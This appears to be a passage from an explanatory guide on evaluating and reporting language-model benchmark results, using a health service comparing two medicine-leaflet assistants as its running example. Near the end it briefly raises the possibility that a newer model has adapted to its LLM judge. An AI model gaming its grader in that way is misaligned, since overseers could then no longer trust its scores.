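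The most detailed official guidance in the United States is NIST AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST announced the first draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. It still appears to be a draft, since an international guide completed in July links to the January version. In November, NIST published *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which asks for comments on a separate draft about uplift, meaning how much AI improves what people can do.

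According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the last part of AI 800-2, on analysis and reporting, tells evaluators to quantify uncertainty, share details and data, and qualify their claims. It suggests publishing results for individual items as well as averages, and describes releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice.

In their comment, the Princeton University researchers mainly criticize the draft for concentrating on capability and neglecting reliability. Two assistants could both pass 78% of the leaflet questions, but one might fail the same 88 questions every time while the other failed a different 88 on each run. The health service could send the first assistant's problem questions to a pharmacist, but it couldn't do this for the second because it wouldn't know which answers would fail. The researchers therefore want reports to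 show how results vary over repeated runs and reworded prompts, whether a model can identify when it is likely to be wrong, and how serious its worst failures are.

They base this on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and they call the findings preliminary. The study was about agents, which take actions such as issuing refunds, so not all of it applies to an assistant that only answers questions. But repeated runs matter for patients' questions too, because a single run can't show whether a model's failures are predictable. The service could repeat just the questions where a mistake would be most dangerous, such as those about overdoses.

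The July guide is *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as the network's first such document. The guide is strongest on record-keeping. Evaluators should record which settings they tried and discarded, and why, which company served the model, and whether its safeguards were on, and they should keep the full logs of the model and the judge. The guide does not cover interpreting results, so it helps evaluators produce a score but not decide what to claim from it.

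The network also advises evaluators to tune prompts on one set of questions and report results from another. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and the rest for the final test. With 400 leaflet questions, that could leave only 100 for the comparison, which would double the standard error of A's lead to about 5 points. The network acknowledges that the number of items matters more than the percentage. The health service should write extra questions for tuning and keep all 400 for the test.

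The network recommends checking a judge's verdicts against human verdicts on a representative sample. A judge can be much more accurate on one model's answers than on another's, as in Fiedler's biology test. The network is therefore too optimistic when it says that using the same rubric and judge for every model ensures that evaluators compare the answers and not differences in grading.

Fiedler's own checklist for judge-based results fills this gap. Evaluators should:

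1. say whether a score is raw or corrected, and name the method;
2. treat a model's own score and a comparison between models as separate tasks;
3. give the size of the calibration set and say whether the models shared it;
4. give intervals and say which kinds of chance variation they include;
5. report the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J, each with an interval;
6. for a comparison, report the difference in J between the models, also with an interval;
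7. make a weaker claim when these figures look bad.

The seventh item is the most important, because evaluators can disclose every figure and still claim too much. The list mainly covers pass-or-fail verdicts and omits where the questions came from and how the evaluators prompted the models. A report on free text therefore needs the more general guidance as well as this list.

### Published results leave most of this out

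Reuel and colleagues collected about 102,000 published results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They checked whether each combination of model, benchmark and metric came with the minimum information needed to repeat the test. For ordinary tests, this was only the temperature and the length limit. Tests of agents also needed details of the software, the plan and the limits on each run. Of the combinations checked, 96.5% lacked at least one of the required details.

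In 180 cases where developers and outsiders had both published a result for the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries contained none of the basic details, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average.

The real gap may be smaller, because the researchers gathered most of this data automatically and their database may lack details that appear only in a paper's appendix. The same problem affects their finding that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the recommended documentation, or about three fields out of 28. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching documentation record, so the median benchmark has none. But a buyer who compares models on a public leaderboard usually has no more information than the database contains. The earlier review of 445 benchmark papers also suggests a gap, since few of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

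Missing details matter more because other people rarely repeat the tests. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results. When more than one organisation had reported the same metric for a model, 94 of 181 sets of scores differed by more than 5%. Some of these differences may be due to chance, which the 5% threshold ignores. Reuel and colleagues also give a much lower figure, 7.2%, for all pairs with more than one reporting party, so the rate depends heavily on which scores count as comparable. If neither report includes the settings, a reader usually can't work out why two scores conflict.

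### What to withhold, and who should see it

Evaluators have good reasons not to publish everything. Published questions can end up in training data, and some test material could help people cause harm. Preparing the material for publication also takes time.

The ISED guide proposes keeping part of each test set private to limit leaks. Holding back a few questions isn't enough, because developers can use the published ones to generate similar questions for training. Evaluators still disagree about how much to withhold, but the guide argues that only a large share makes a substantial difference.

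The health service could release a table of 400 rows without revealing its questions. Each row would give a leaflet number, the type of question, and the verdicts on A and B with each template. Readers could then recalculate the interval, account for questions that share a leaflet, and reweight the results to match their own mix of simple and complex questions.

But they couldn't check whether the verdicts were right. To let them check, the service could pick ten leaflets at random, publish all 40 questions about them with both models' answers, and never use those questions again. Picking at random stops the evaluators from choosing flattering examples. At its estimated error rates, the judge would be wrong about roughly 12 of the 80 answers, which is enough for a pharmacist to see what sort of mistakes it makes.

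For dangerous subjects such as weapons, ISED suggests describing how the evaluators built and checked the test, perhaps with invented examples. Governments and other trusted bodies could see more detail, and developers could receive details of the weaknesses in their own models. If the health service found a wording that made A recommend a lethal dose, it should send the wording to A's developer and tell the public only that such a weakness exists.

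Independent auditors can check what the public can't see. They could confirm that the prompts match the published description, rescore a sample of private answers, and look for discarded results. Major AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the results useful. At a minimum, auditors should publish what they examined, what the company withheld, and whether they could reproduce the score.

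An agency can also run the test itself. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a voluntary NIST programme that tests models on data kept from their developers. NIST warned against reading too much into the early results, because the programme is starting with only a few datasets and tasks.

The effort involved is a weaker reason for withholding information, since evaluation software can save the settings and answers automatically. Writing the explanations takes longer, and Reuel and colleagues note that people have rarely adopted documentation forms they must fill in by hand. Their own system fills in what it can from existing records. Templates may also help, such as those Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) drafted for NIST in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*.

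ISED says disclosure should be proportional to a system's risks and likely impact. A small team with little time should start by recording the exact versions, prompts, settings and answers, and improve its explanation later, because it can't recover unsaved answers once the developer withdraws the model.

### A specimen report for the two assistants

The health service's one-page report could read as follows, with an annex for the technical details.

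> **Assistants A and B: answers to questions about medicine leaflets**
>
> The health service ran this test to help it choose an assistant to answer patients' questions about their medicine leaflets. The test does not show which assistant is better in general. A did better in the original test, but its lead depends on the prompt template, the mix of questions and the accuracy of the judge.

| Comparison | A | B | A's lead |
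|---|---|---|---|
| Original template and questions | 78% | 74% | +4 points (95% interval −0.8 to +8.8) |
| Average over five templates | 76% | 75% | +1 point (range −3 to +5) |
| Equal numbers of simple and complex questions | 67.5% | 72.5% | −5 points (standard error 3 to 5) |
| Corrected, if the judge is equally accurate on both | 80% | 73.3% | +6.7 points |
| Corrected, if the judge catches only half of A's bad answers | 70% | 73.3% | −3.3 points |

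> The evaluators wrote four questions about each of 100 leaflets, 320 simple and 80 complex in total. An answer passes if it is correct, faithful to the leaflet and safe. The questions are unpublished, but both developers' computers received them during the test. The judge, a language model, gave all the verdicts. In a check on 200 other answers, it passed 90% of the acceptable ones and failed 70% of the unacceptable ones. This check was too small to show whether the judge is equally accurate on both assistants. Only one pharmacist labelled each answer, so the evaluators can't say how often pharmacists would agree. The interval in the first row covers the choice of questions and chance variation in the answers, and allows for questions that share a leaflet, but it does not cover the choice of template or the judge's errors. The evaluators tried five templates and report all the results. With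 the original template, A does better if fewer than a third of patients' questions are complex, and B does better if more are. Before choosing, the service will record the mix of questions in a pilot, and pharmacists will label a random sample of each assistant's answers. The health service paid for the test and has no financial ties to either developer. The annex contains the exact versions, prompts, settings and rubric, and the verdict on every question.

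The corrected lead of 6.7 points depends on the judge being equally accurate on both assistants, which the evaluators haven't established. They could have published only that figure and described the method accurately, but Fiedler warns against choosing whichever method gives the most favourable estimate. Putting the last two rows together shows readers how much the lead depends on assuming equal accuracy.

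The report is useful to a buyer even without a general ranking. A hospital whose patients mostly ask complex questions has some reason to try B first, although B's lead on the even mix could be due to chance.

### Comparing scores from different years

Plotting a model's scores over several years and extending the line, as a forecaster might want to do, only makes sense if the test has stayed the same. That means the same items, including their source text, the same set-up and the same judge version. ISED gives the example of a question about who is prime minister of Canada, where the right answer changes over time. The right answer to a question about the maximum dose can also change when the manufacturer updates the leaflet.

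Version numbers can help a forecaster find breaks in a series of scores. The network recommends labels such as "v1.0.0", where a change in the first number marks a significant change in the test's design. A forecaster shouldn't extend a trend across such a change without measuring its effect. The jump in OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 scores, for example, reflected a new set-up as well as a new model.

If the health service replaces its judge, it can measure the effect by rescoring last year's answers, provided it kept them and not just their score. Suppose A scored 78% last year and its successor scores 85% this year with a new judge. If the new judge scores last year's answers at 82%, four of the seven points come from the change of judge and three from the answers.

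As Fiedler notes, the service can measure the new judge's errors on old answers without new human labels, by running the judge on answers that pharmacists have already labelled. Pharmacists should still label some of the successor model's answers, in case that model has adapted to the judge.

If the questions change, the service needs a different way to link this year's scores to last year's. It could test last year's version of A on this year's questions. If that version scored 78% on the old questions and scores 72% on the new ones, the new test is about six points harder for it. Commercial models may become unavailable, so the service could also store a model with downloadable weights and test it every year with the same settings.

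Reusing some old questions provides another link, but it is imprecise if only a few are reused. With 100 reused questions, the standard error of the change would be about 5 points if the two versions' results differed as often as A's and B's do. A forecaster who found a three-point gain this way couldn't rule out that nothing had changed. The forecast should include this uncertainty as well as the uncertainty in each year's score.

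A consistent trend in one measure may not carry over to another. The Princeton University researchers found that accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability improved only slightly. Newer models may differ, but anyone forecasting reliability needs to measure it repeatedly rather than infer it from accuracy.

If the service has changed the test and has no stored answers, shared questions or old model to link the versions, the forecaster should start a new line on the chart.
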